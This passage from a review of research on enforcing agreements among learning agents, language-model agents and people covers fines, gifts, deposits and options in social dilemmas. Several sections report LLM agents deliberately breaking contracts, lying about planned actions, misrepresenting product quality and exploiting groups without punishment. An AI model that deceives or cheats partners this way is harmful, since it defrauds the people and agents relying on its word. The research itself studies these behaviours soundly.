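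Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps a share s of its own payoff and passes the rest to the other. (Since the payoffs are negative, the players are sharing losses.) Mutual cooperation still gives each −1. A player that defects against a cooperator keeps s × 0 and takes on 1 − s of the other's −3, which makes −3(1 − s). Cooperating is better if

−1 > −3(1 − s), which means s < 2/3.

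The condition is the same against a defector, so each player must give away more than a third of its payoff.

In the Public Goods game with n agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back 1.2/n. If each agent keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, investing is worthwhile when s is below 1.2/n. Two agents can therefore each keep up to 60 per cent of their payoffs, but eight can keep only 15 per cent. In some games that Willis and colleagues designed, cooperation was no harder to secure in a large group, provided that the agents could choose whom to share with, but in others the agents had to give up almost all of their payoffs.

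If an agreement transfers only the minimum needed for cooperation, any chance of default can remove the incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if transfers arrive with probability p, a promise to give away 1 − s transfers only p(1 − s) on average, and this must exceed 1/3 for players to cooperate. Players who agreed to share half would cooperate as long as p was above 2/3, while players who agreed to share just over a third would need transfers to be nearly certain. Willis and colleagues leave open how to hold agents to the agreement, but mention reputation and legal contracts as possibilities.

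### Alliances and guaranteed actions

Hughes and colleagues guaranteed actions instead of payments. Once two agents' offers matched, the simulator blocked every move except the promised one. They tested this in a game for three players with five chips each. On each turn, a player either gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it.

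If all three players throw their chips away, each gets a third of the prize. Two players who trade chips with each other can get half each, but one who accepts chips and gives none back can win alone. The two potential allies therefore face a social dilemma. The researchers also generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random, and in 54 per cent of them some fixed behavior by one player created a social dilemma for the other two.

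Agents trained without contracts soon stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another's moves, the copied agent learned to give, since it could count on getting chips back. Contracts had a similar effect. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two regularly shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and threw away fewer chips.

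The contracts did not raise the total reward, because the prize was always 1 and the allies gained exactly what the third player lost. Contracts that only fix actions also have a limit that contracts with guaranteed payments avoid. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that in Cleanup, no selfish agent would agree to clean the river while another eats the apples. The agent would need to be paid, and a contract that only fixes actions includes no payment.

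Hughes and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. An agent had six steps to do what it had promised and received a penalty of 1 if it failed. Early in training, agents act more or less at random and break most of their promises, so they learn to avoid penalties by never signing. To prevent this, the researchers made each agent propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents learned to keep their promises and eventually formed alliances without being made to, but they gave away fewer chips than under guaranteed actions. Hughes and colleagues think this was because the agents did not always keep their contracts, which left some reason for distrust.

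This is the closest any of these studies came to comparing two strengths of enforcement in the same game. The comparison is loose because the researchers also changed the learning settings, added a deadline and forced agents to sign during training. The penalty was also not especially weak, since it was as large as the whole prize and an agent punished for a breach could do little better than break even. Imperfect learning probably explains some of the remaining breaches. The deadline may explain others, since the game lasts only 15 turns and a promise made near the end could fall due after the game is over.

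### Gifts

Other researchers have studied reward transfers without promises. In the simplest version of gifting, an agent may give away some of its own reward at any time but never has to, so there is no obligation to breach. The simulator carries out the transfer.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev et al., 2021) proves that letting agents give each other gifts adds no equilibria to a game played once, in which agents choose their gifts and actions simultaneously. Whatever the others do, an agent that gives a gift would earn more by taking the same action and keeping its money. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium, and the original equilibria remain, including mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

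Christoffersen and colleagues cite this proof for the general claim that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. The proof covers only pure strategies, in which agents don't randomize, but the same reasoning works for random strategies. Its restriction to games played once is more serious because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeating a game may create new equilibria in which one agent's behavior depends on receiving a gift. Harvest and Cleanup last 1,000 steps, so the proof does not show what gifts could achieve there.

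Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents learn to play. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a Stag Hunt in which hunting together earned each agent a reward of 2 and foraging earned 1, and they varied the loss from hunting alone. In the runs with gifts, an agent could give 10 to the other. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with both agents hunting.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
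|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky and did slight harm when it wasn't, perhaps because the extra actions made learning harder. Even in the best case, about four runs in five failed to reach the better equilibrium. The researchers attribute the benefit to reduced risk, but in a game played once, an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift cannot make hunting the better choice. Gifts must instead help by changing the course of learning. Christoffersen and colleagues found that gifting did no better than separate training in a Stag Hunt where hunting alone carried no penalty, which is consistent with gifts helping only when hunting is risky.

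*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced gifting in a version of Harvest with ten agents. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. Without gifts, the agents learned to pick apples faster than the apples grew back, and from about the 1,500th to the 3,500th training episode they stripped the field. They recovered by using the beam to remove one another until few enough agents were left for the apples to last.

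Agents that could give away their own reward largely avoided this collapse and reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner. Generosity only partly explains this. During training, the program makes agents take random actions, including gifts they would not otherwise make. Givers lost reward only if someone was in range, so agents learned early to remove whoever stood in front of them. They were already good at this by the time apples ran short. Agents that gave from a separate allowance, which they could not keep for themselves, lost nothing by giving and went through the full collapse.

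Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts encouraged restraint. When they switched off gifts and beams and tested agents saved at different points in training, those that had given away their own reward had become greedy more slowly. But all the agents eventually became greedy and almost stopped giving. They couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't reward generous neighbors or shun selfish ones.

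### Incentives that an agent learns to offer

A gifting agent has to discover by trial and error that its gifts can change what others do. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang and colleagues built this effect into the learning method. Each agent learns an incentive function, which determines how much it rewards others for their actions. To improve this function, the agent calculates how a reward would change the recipient's learning, and how the recipient's new behavior would then affect the agent's own payoff.

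The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a selfish agent might offer such rewards. If both players would otherwise defect, a player who gives the other a reward of just over 1 for cooperating ends up with just below −1 instead of −2. Yang and colleagues report that their agents learned mutual cooperation in a matrix game and a near-optimal division of labor in Cleanup. The agents also consistently found the best outcome in a small game called Escape Room, where standard learning agents failed.

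No contract obliges these agents to reward others for their help. If an agent stops offering rewards during training, the recipient gradually learns to stop helping, so training works like a repeated relationship. This protects the recipient only while it keeps learning. If the developers froze the recipient's behavior after training, the other agent could stop giving rewards and still receive its help.

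### The gifting baseline as a test of enforcement

Christoffersen and colleagues compared agents with contracts to agents with gifts, and the gap between them might seem to measure the value of enforcement. Agents could give as much as a contract could transfer, except in Emergency Merge, where a lower limit of 10 per step improved gifting results. With the standard algorithm, agents with contracts did far better than agents with gifts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-agent Cleanup. In the larger versions of Cleanup, agents trained with MOCA also earned more than agents with gifts.

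In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could make gifts in one extra step after the game. This resembles letting a defector decide whether to hand over the 1.5. Nothing afterwards rewards a gift, so a selfish agent gives nothing and expects nothing. The experiment confirms that learning agents reach this result, and to that extent it shows what happens when payment is voluntary.

But gifting removes much more than enforcement. The agents cannot propose terms and agree on them, so the baseline cannot show what they would do with an unenforced contract. A gift can reward good conduct, but it cannot fine bad conduct as the contract in Harvest does. The researchers also wrote useful conditions into each contract, such as a charge for eating an isolated apple, while agents with gifts had to learn when giving might help and had an extra choice to explore at every step. Agents trained with MOCA also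 had a training method designed for contracts.

In Harvest, Christoffersen and colleagues tested the gifting baseline without the beam, although learning to use the beam early was a main reason why gifts had helped in Lupu and Precup's version.

A direct test of the enforcement assumption would keep the proposals, terms and training the same and change only what happens when a payment falls due. The simulator could let the debtor decide whether to pay, or it could collect the payment with a known probability.

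### Agents that break agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let agents break their agreements without a penalty from the simulator. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them simultaneously, and the rules do not enforce promises. Players still need allies, because an army rarely advances without support.

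Kramár and colleagues let agents negotiate contracts about their joint plans, and these agents outperformed agents that could not negotiate. The researchers then found that groups of negotiating agents were vulnerable to agents that made agreements and broke them. When the negotiating agents were inclined to sanction contract-breakers, the advantage of breaking agreements was much smaller.

Kramár and colleagues' agents thus did part of the enforcer's work. Violations are easy to detect in Diplomacy because all orders become public every turn and agreements about specific moves leave little room for dispute. Punishment is harder, because a player that uses its armies to retaliate can't use them elsewhere. An agent with a built-in inclination to sanction may do so even when it would gain more by not retaliating. The experiment therefore shows that sanctions can protect agreements, but it is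 weaker evidence that purely selfish agents would choose to impose them. Sanctions also deter less near the end of a game.

### Agents that learn to punish

In Harvest, agents can also learn to use a punishment when there is no agreement to enforce. Lupu and Precup's agents removed one another from the field, which saved the apples, but they did not single out those who picked too many. Removing any competitor was useful, whether or not it had behaved well. Willis and colleagues cite earlier work on the same danger, that selfish agents may punish cooperators to stop them from succeeding.

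Designers can direct punishment at selfish agents by changing the other agents' incentives. Willis and colleagues describe a method that penalizes an agent for earning less than the average. If one agent profits by acting selfishly, the others fall below the average and have an incentive to punish it. The method relies on a designer who can give every agent that incentive, rather than on an enforcer.

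Christoffersen and colleagues also cite research on agents that learn social norms, which apply to everyone without explicit consent. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that rules with no useful purpose of their own can help agents learn to comply with norms and punish violations, plausibly because they give the agents more practice. However, such rules also require agents to give up harmless behavior and put effort into policing it.

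### Payments that sometimes fail

None of these studies varied how often the enforcer collected a payment that was due, how often it fined the wrong agent, how late a payment arrived or how much an agent had available to pay. Two of Christoffersen and colleagues' games are simple enough that one can calculate how unreliable collection must be before it should begin to matter.

Suppose the agents choose the largest fine allowed and the simulator collects it with probability p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with n agents, an agent that defects while everyone else cooperates gains 1 and risks a fine of n, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium if p exceeds 1/n. In Public Goods, an agent that keeps a unit gains 1 − 1.2/n and risks a fine of 1.2, so it invests if 1.2p exceeds 1 − 1.2/n.

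| Number of agents | Prisoner's Dilemma: p must exceed | Public Goods: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can survive a lower collection rate in larger groups only because the researchers let the maximum fine grow with the group. In Public Goods, the maximum fine stays at 1.2 as the group grows, while each investor's own return shrinks. A collection rate of 90 per cent would be enough to sustain cooperation in every case, so an experiment would have to test rates well below that to find where cooperation breaks down.

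Cleanup would be more sensitive to missed payments, because the cleaner expects to be paid whenever it works. If only half the payments arrived, the other agents would have to promise twice as much per piece of waste to give the cleaner the same average reward. They could do so only if the original rate was no more than 0.1, half the maximum.

Learning agents might also stop cooperating even when fines are collected often enough to deter defection in theory. With eight agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a fine of 8 is collected 15 per cent of the time, a defector loses 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it gains. But most of its defections would go unfined, and it might need many trials to learn that the occasional fine outweighs the gains. Only an experiment can show whether a given learning algorithm would learn this. Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison used language models and tested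 only full enforcement and no enforcement.

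## Experiments with language-model agents

Reinforcement-learning agents have to discover by trial and error that a fine is worth avoiding. A language model can work this out from a written description of the rules, and it can also negotiate a contract in ordinary words. Its behavior then depends partly on whether the researcher tells it to maximize its own profit, to keep its promises, or neither. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guaranteed every contract payment, while Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) left the models free to break their contracts.

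### Guaranteed payments in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the running example with 3 added to every payoff, so a fine of more than 1 again makes cooperation dominant. In the Public Goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a fund that grows by half and pays all three equally. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and another decides whether to share the returns. Sharing gives each of them 10, but if the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus 2 dollars, and the other gets that price minus 2 dollars. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to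 2 dollars.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

In the contract condition, each model first proposed a contract that set payments between the players for particular actions. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. If the players accepted the winning contract, they played the game once and the program made all the payments. Every player had a say in the terms, unlike in the reward-transfer theorem.

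The researchers compared contracts with three other arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again after each round with a probability of 0.8. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see what its new partner had done recently. Under mediation, a player could delegate its move to a program that chose an action based on how many others had also delegated. The models designed and voted on the program's rule, which every player could read before deciding whether to delegate. Mediation is thus a form of action commitment, which the simulator guarantees just as it guarantees contract payments.

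In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more points gradually replace those that earn fewer.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
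| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts achieved only 80 per cent of the gain from cooperation. Every payment was guaranteed, so unpaid debts can't explain the shortfall, and badly written contracts are a more likely reason. In the Public Goods game, 94 per cent of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, but only 81 per cent did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, a contract has to charge the second player more than 10 for keeping the investor's returns. Claude's proposals did so 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

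The contracts also divided the gain unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450.

Contracts beat repetition by 0.21 in the mixed group of models, but by less than 0.01 after selection had removed the less successful ones. After selection, then, guaranteed payments brought almost no benefit beyond what repeated games achieved without an enforcer. The conditions favored repetition, however, because the players saw each other's recent moves without error and usually expected to meet again.

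Reputation did much worse, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that it can support cooperation too. The models did worse when they were told about a partner's earlier partners, although in theory this information should help them tell whether the partner defected out of greed or to punish a cheat. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Designers of a market that publishes agents' records therefore can't assume that language models will reward good conduct, as the medieval traders in Milgrom and colleagues' model do.

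### A supply contract that nobody enforces

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim, a test environment in which a caterer supplies a customer with pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even-numbered weeks. The contract sets the prices, quantities and payment dates, but the customer can pay any amount, including nothing, and the caterer can deliver less than it owes. Neither can claim a refund, renegotiate or send a message after signing.

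Both sides see every payment and delivery, so a breach is easy to detect. The customer has a harder time telling why the caterer failed to deliver. In some versions of the game, ingredient prices vary, orders arrive incomplete and stock spoils, and only the caterer can see these problems.

The researchers generated 180 contracts to study how well models keep contracts, separately from how well they write them. The contracts covered six environments, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of clauses for dealing with problems, such as a reduced payment after a short delivery. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and programs with fixed strategies played 4,860 test games.

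One of these programs was the rational conditional complier, which earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. If it detects a breach by the other side, it stops paying or delivering for the rest of the game. It broke the contract first in only 2.8 per cent of its games as a caterer, so a model playing against it faced little risk of being cheated.

The models nevertheless broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games against this program. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 did so in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16 per cent. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment, which falls due after the last delivery, when the caterer has nothing left to withhold. It complied in 83 per cent of payment weeks, about the rate expected from missing one payment in six.

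GPT-5.6 Sol gained only modestly from withholding the final payment. As a customer, it ended with an average of 366 dollars, counting unspent money and the value of the meals, compared with 344 for the conditional complier in the same role. Withholding the payment doesn't reduce the joint payoff, because the customer keeps exactly what the caterer loses. It would do more harm if caterers foresaw the breach and refused to make the last delivery, but the conditional complier doesn't anticipate breaches.

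Caterers could face the opposite temptation, to stop delivering, if the customer had already paid for much of the food. In one game, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Such a breach lowers the joint payoff whenever the undelivered meals are worth more to the customer than their ingredients cost.

In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help judge which breaches were deliberate. They classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 per cent of caterers'. Customers only had to decide how much to pay, whereas caterers also had to plan purchases under uncertainty, and some of their failures may have been mistakes.

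In the environments with random shocks, the models broke contracts about as often when a competent caterer had a 95 per cent chance of fulfilling the terms as when it had a 55 per cent chance. Extra clauses for handling shortfalls made no clear difference either. The models were fairly good at protecting themselves against partners that never paid or delivered. They almost always stopped fulfilling their own side of the contract, although Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 dollars on average as a caterer before stopping.

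The researchers had told the models to maximize their own profit or utility. When the researchers also told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches dropped to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games. Customers' earnings generally fell towards those of the conditional complier, as expected when customers make payments they could have withheld. Caterers' earnings fell well below the complier's. A caterer can keep its contracts and earn more, as the complier did, so the models probably also planned their production poorly.

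An instruction to keep contracts can partly replace an enforcer, but an agent's owner usually writes its instructions and would profit from leaving this one out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will probably require institutions that give agents and their owners a reason to comply.

The contracts that the models wrote for themselves had flaws that better enforcement wouldn't have fixed. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no deal. In one of the most unpredictable environments, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models added clauses for handling shortfalls only when the researchers prompted them to, and these clauses did little to improve the contracts.

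### Why the two results don't add up to a measure of enforcement

In one experiment, where payments were guaranteed, contracts achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain. In another, where payments were not guaranteed, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 per cent of its contracts as a customer. The difference between these results does not measure the effect of enforcement, because the experiments had no models in common and used different tasks. In the first, models played single-move games against one another, while in the second they played against programs under an 11-week supply contract.

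The two figures also measure different things. The 80 per cent is a share of the gain in payoffs, while the 90 per cent is the share of games with at least one breach, however small. If the customer receives every meal but makes only five of the six payments, the game counts towards the 90 per cent, even though the caterer and customer may together have gained everything the contract could give them. Models could also comply fully with a bad contract and gain nothing from it.

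The prompts also differed, but both studies told the models to pursue their own payoff, so neither shows what models do without such an instruction. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the simulator made the payments, so a selfish model had no way to breach. In ContractSim, the same instruction gave a model a reason to breach whenever doing so would raise its payoff. The breach rate there depended heavily on the prompt, as the large effect of the added instructions shows.

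Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by using the same models and games with and without enforcement. In their Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, enforcement helped models told to be selfish but not models without that instruction.

### Promises without a contract

Other experiments confirm that whether models keep their word depends heavily on the setting. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90 per cent of departures from the announcement were already in the agent's private plan. Customers' breaches in ContractSim were also mostly deliberate.

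The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announcements in another, so a single breach rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a new setting. The three models that Shi and colleagues tested also differed in whether they treated an announcement as binding or as cheap talk. When models that differed in this way played together, a gap in their payoffs opened in the first round and lasted through the final one. A model that honors its announcements may therefore do well among copies of itself but badly in a market with models from other companies.

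An agent can also be honest but uncooperative if it avoids promising anything useful. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Without communication or a manager, Claude cooperated every time, Grok 16 per cent of the time and Qwen never. Grok's deception rate was only 0.9 per cent. When the agents could talk, Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 per cent of them, about ten times the rate of any other model.

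### Enforced contracts in a trading game

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares unenforced promises with enforced contracts in a game adapted from Colored Trails, which researchers have long used to study bargaining. Two players cross a four-by-four board, mostly of red and blue squares, and give up a chip of the matching color for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards at least one of them needs the other's help. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

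In the version without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of the other's moves, but nothing forced it to pay. The models failed to honor 32 per cent of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include cases where a player no longer had the promised chip, so they overstate how often models deliberately broke promises.

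In the main contract condition, the players first negotiated over which squares each would provide chips for. A separate language model, acting as a judge, turned their agreement into a table that both players had to accept. The program transferred the chips automatically whenever a player entered a square listed in the table. If a player didn't have the chip it owed, it immediately received a score of zero. Average joint reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

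Besides enforcement, the contracts gave players a period of negotiation and a written record. In another condition, which shows how much the form of a contract matters, the players negotiated in the same way, but nobody turned the result into a table. Instead, the judge reread the conversation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the program transferred the chip.

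On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, these were the shares of games in which both players reached the goal:

| Agreement | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Contract written as a table | 79% |
| Contract left as a conversation | 46% |

Enforcement alone therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. Under both kinds of contract, each player agreed to cover about 1.3 squares on average, fewer than the two that the other needed. The players had to make up the difference with further promises, but they proposed only 1.4 per game when the contract was a conversation, compared with 3.0 when it was a table. They treated the incomplete contract as if it were enough, citing it as the reason for 94 per cent of the trades they turned down when it was a conversation and 74 per cent when it was a table.

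On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, contracts in table form raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In the reward-transfer theorem, by contrast, the proposer takes the whole gain. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out which squares they should ask the other player to cover.

They also tried a contract closer to the reward-transfer kind, in which a player could promise the other up to 20 of its points for reaching the goal. These contracts were often very unequal. On 39 per cent of the boards, only one player received any points from the other for finishing.

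These results come from six models, each playing only against a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 played every board five times, and the other models played each board once. The results show little about how an enforced contract would work between different models, because a model may agree on terms more easily with its own copy.

### Punishment by the group

A group can also enforce a rule without a contract. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) studied language models that fished from a shared stock. The models often cooperated among themselves, but a single greedy outsider caused the stock to collapse within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't prevent it. When a majority vote could immediately return an offender's catch to the stock, results improved by 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models. The experiment had eight runs.

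Expelling the outsider and returning the catch later both worked less well. Delay probably mattered because fish returned too late can't help a stock that has already collapsed. Restitution also has an advantage over a fine when an offender doesn't respond to incentives, because it still repairs some of the damage.

The vote replaced a judge, but the simulator still made collection certain by taking the fish from an unwilling agent without using any resources. The method also depends on the majority voting honestly, since a greedy majority could take a careful minority's catch. The recent Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so the need for formal enforcement varied with the model.

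Voting after each catch avoids the wasteful catch limits in Huang and colleagues' enforced contracts, because no one has to set the right limit in advance. But the two fisheries had different problems, since an outsider was bent on overfishing in one and the models restricted fishing too much in the other.

Language models are less reliable when individual agents have to decide whom to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested groups of four agents that contributed to a shared fund over ten rounds and could impose costly sanctions on one another. When such sanctions are available, people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round, but the language models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributors from the start, before anyone had a record to judge. How much an agent punished others was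 almost unrelated to whether it had been punished in the previous round.

The researchers also varied the sanction's name, using words such as "fee", "deduction" and "punishment". They concluded that its cost, not its name, had reduced cooperation. In theory, sanctions protect cooperation only if agents direct them at those who fail to contribute, which these models didn't do. The successful vote in the fishery required much less of each agent, because the offender was an obvious outsider and the program carried out the penalty.

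Some models may avoid enforcement if they have the choice. According to *PAVE* (2026), Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group that punished free riders and one that didn't. Models trained to reason step by step systematically joined the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Voluntary enforcement may therefore fail to attract the agents most likely to exploit others.

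### Deposits in an online market

A deposit gives an enforcer something to collect from, and posting one can be optional. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality products and how to advertise them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. In one version, buyers could only rate sellers, and the ratings became public after a delay. A second version kept the ratings but let a seller back its claim with a warrant, a deposit that it lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim.

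A seller that advertises a low-quality product as high quality still gets the high price. It saves the difference in production costs, C(high) − C(low), and loses the deposit E if a buyer challenges the warrant. If buyers challenge false warrants with probability p, lying under a warrant is more profitable than honesty when

C(high) − C(low) > pE.

The condition resembles the one for a fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that p now depends on the buyers. A buyer who challenges a false claim receives the deposit minus the cost of the challenge, so it has a reason to challenge whenever the deposit exceeds that cost. The simulator then determines the product's true quality without error and transfers the money.

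Lei and colleagues found that sellers exploited weaknesses in the ratings by misrepresenting quality, and that warrants reduced this deception and improved welfare. Welfare also stayed higher and more stable with warrants when the researchers sent the sellers messages that put them under financial pressure.

Because the market and the model stayed the same, this is a better test of enforcement than a comparison between separate studies. Even so, the warrants made some lies expensive and also gave buyers new information, by showing which sellers were willing to risk a deposit. A seller could still lie without offering a warrant, so the scheme's success depended partly on whether buyers avoided products that didn't have one. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer models may exploit such a market differently.

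### An option that the buyer can escape

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced the sharpest contrast so far by changing a single clause. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, they tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on what economists call the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because nobody else has any use for the machine. A seller that foresees this won't adapt the machine, and the two lose a joint gain of $4,000.

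An option to buy at 15,000 dollars can solve the problem. The buyer sees whether the seller has adapted the machine before deciding whether to use the option. Using it is worthwhile only if the machine is worth 22,000. If the buyer has no other way to get the machine, the seller can adapt it and make a profit of 7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, the buyer will again offer almost nothing.

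The researchers ran 288 games under each of five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Sellers that adapted the machine |
|---|---|
| No contract | 0% |
| No contract, but a suggested price of 15,000 | 0% |
| Automatic sale at 15,000 | 0% |
| Option, with no other sale allowed | 100% |
| Option, but the buyer may make a new offer instead | 0% |

In the automatic sale, the seller would get 15,000 whether or not it adapted the machine, so it had no reason to adapt it. The buyers foresaw this and refused to sign. Under the option that allowed new offers, one seller wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

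The sellers' pessimism was justified. Buyers without a contract, or with the escapable option, offered at most 1,000 dollars for the machine when the researchers told them that the seller had already adapted it. People behaved differently in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with the same strategic structure, where sellers invested in 67 per cent of pairs under the escapable option.

The simulator would have collected any agreed price under either option. The options differed in whether the parties could replace the contract after the seller had invested. Both parties would accept a new deal at that point, but the prospect of this ordinary renegotiation was enough to prevent the investment. To enforce the inescapable option outside a simulation, someone would have to stop a willing buyer and seller from making another deal.

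Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, so the models could have been repeating a textbook answer. Yao and colleagues therefore lowered the option price until the buyer would use the option even if the seller hadn't adapted the machine. Adapting it would then only have added to the seller's costs, and no seller did so. The models thus responded to the payoffs rather than investing whenever a contract included an option.

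In another experiment, the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit and no longer asked sellers to state their expected revenue. The sellers still invested every time under the inescapable option and never under the escapable one or without a contract. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that models without a selfish instruction cooperated much more after making an agreement that nobody would enforce. The studies used different models, but communication may also explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' models negotiated their agreements, while the buyers and sellers saw only each other's moves, so they could not promise a fair price.

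The results were all or nothing partly because the contract either always allowed a new offer or never did. Suppose that the ban on new offers fails with probability r and that the buyer offers nothing when it fails. A seller that adapts the machine then has an expected profit of 15,000 × (1 − r) − 8,000 dollars, so it should invest if r is below 7/15, or about 47 per cent. None of these experiments tested intermediate probabilities, so they don't show whether language models would keep investing up to that threshold or stop at a much lower r.

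## Experiments with people

Economists tested side payments and weak enforcement on people long before anyone tried them on language models. Participants typically play for small amounts of real money. They keep more promises than selfish players would, but cooperate less than theory predicts when payment is certain.

### Offers to pay for cooperation

In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999), each player makes a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. In the running example, mutual offers of 1.5 produce the same payoffs as the fine of 1.5, although the payments cancel when both players cooperate rather than when both defect. But each player decides alone what to offer, so neither needs the other to accept a contract.

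Andreoni and Varian's own game had unequal payoffs:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **First defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

The first player gains 3 by defecting and the second gains 4, whatever the other does. To induce cooperation, the second must therefore offer the first at least 3, and the first must offer the second at least 4. Offers of exactly these amounts leave both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and offers one unit higher make cooperation dominant. Selfish players who work backwards should make one of these pairs of offers and then always cooperate.

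In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005), people cooperated 26 per cent of the time without offers of payment and 50.5 per cent of the time with them. Theory predicts a rise from 0 to 100 per cent, so guaranteed payments had about a quarter of the predicted effect. Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity affected the results.

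In a study published in a journal in 2007, Charness and colleagues ran a larger set of games with 144 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each version, 32 people could make binding offers and 16 could not. Everyone played 25 rounds anonymously, with randomly changing partners.

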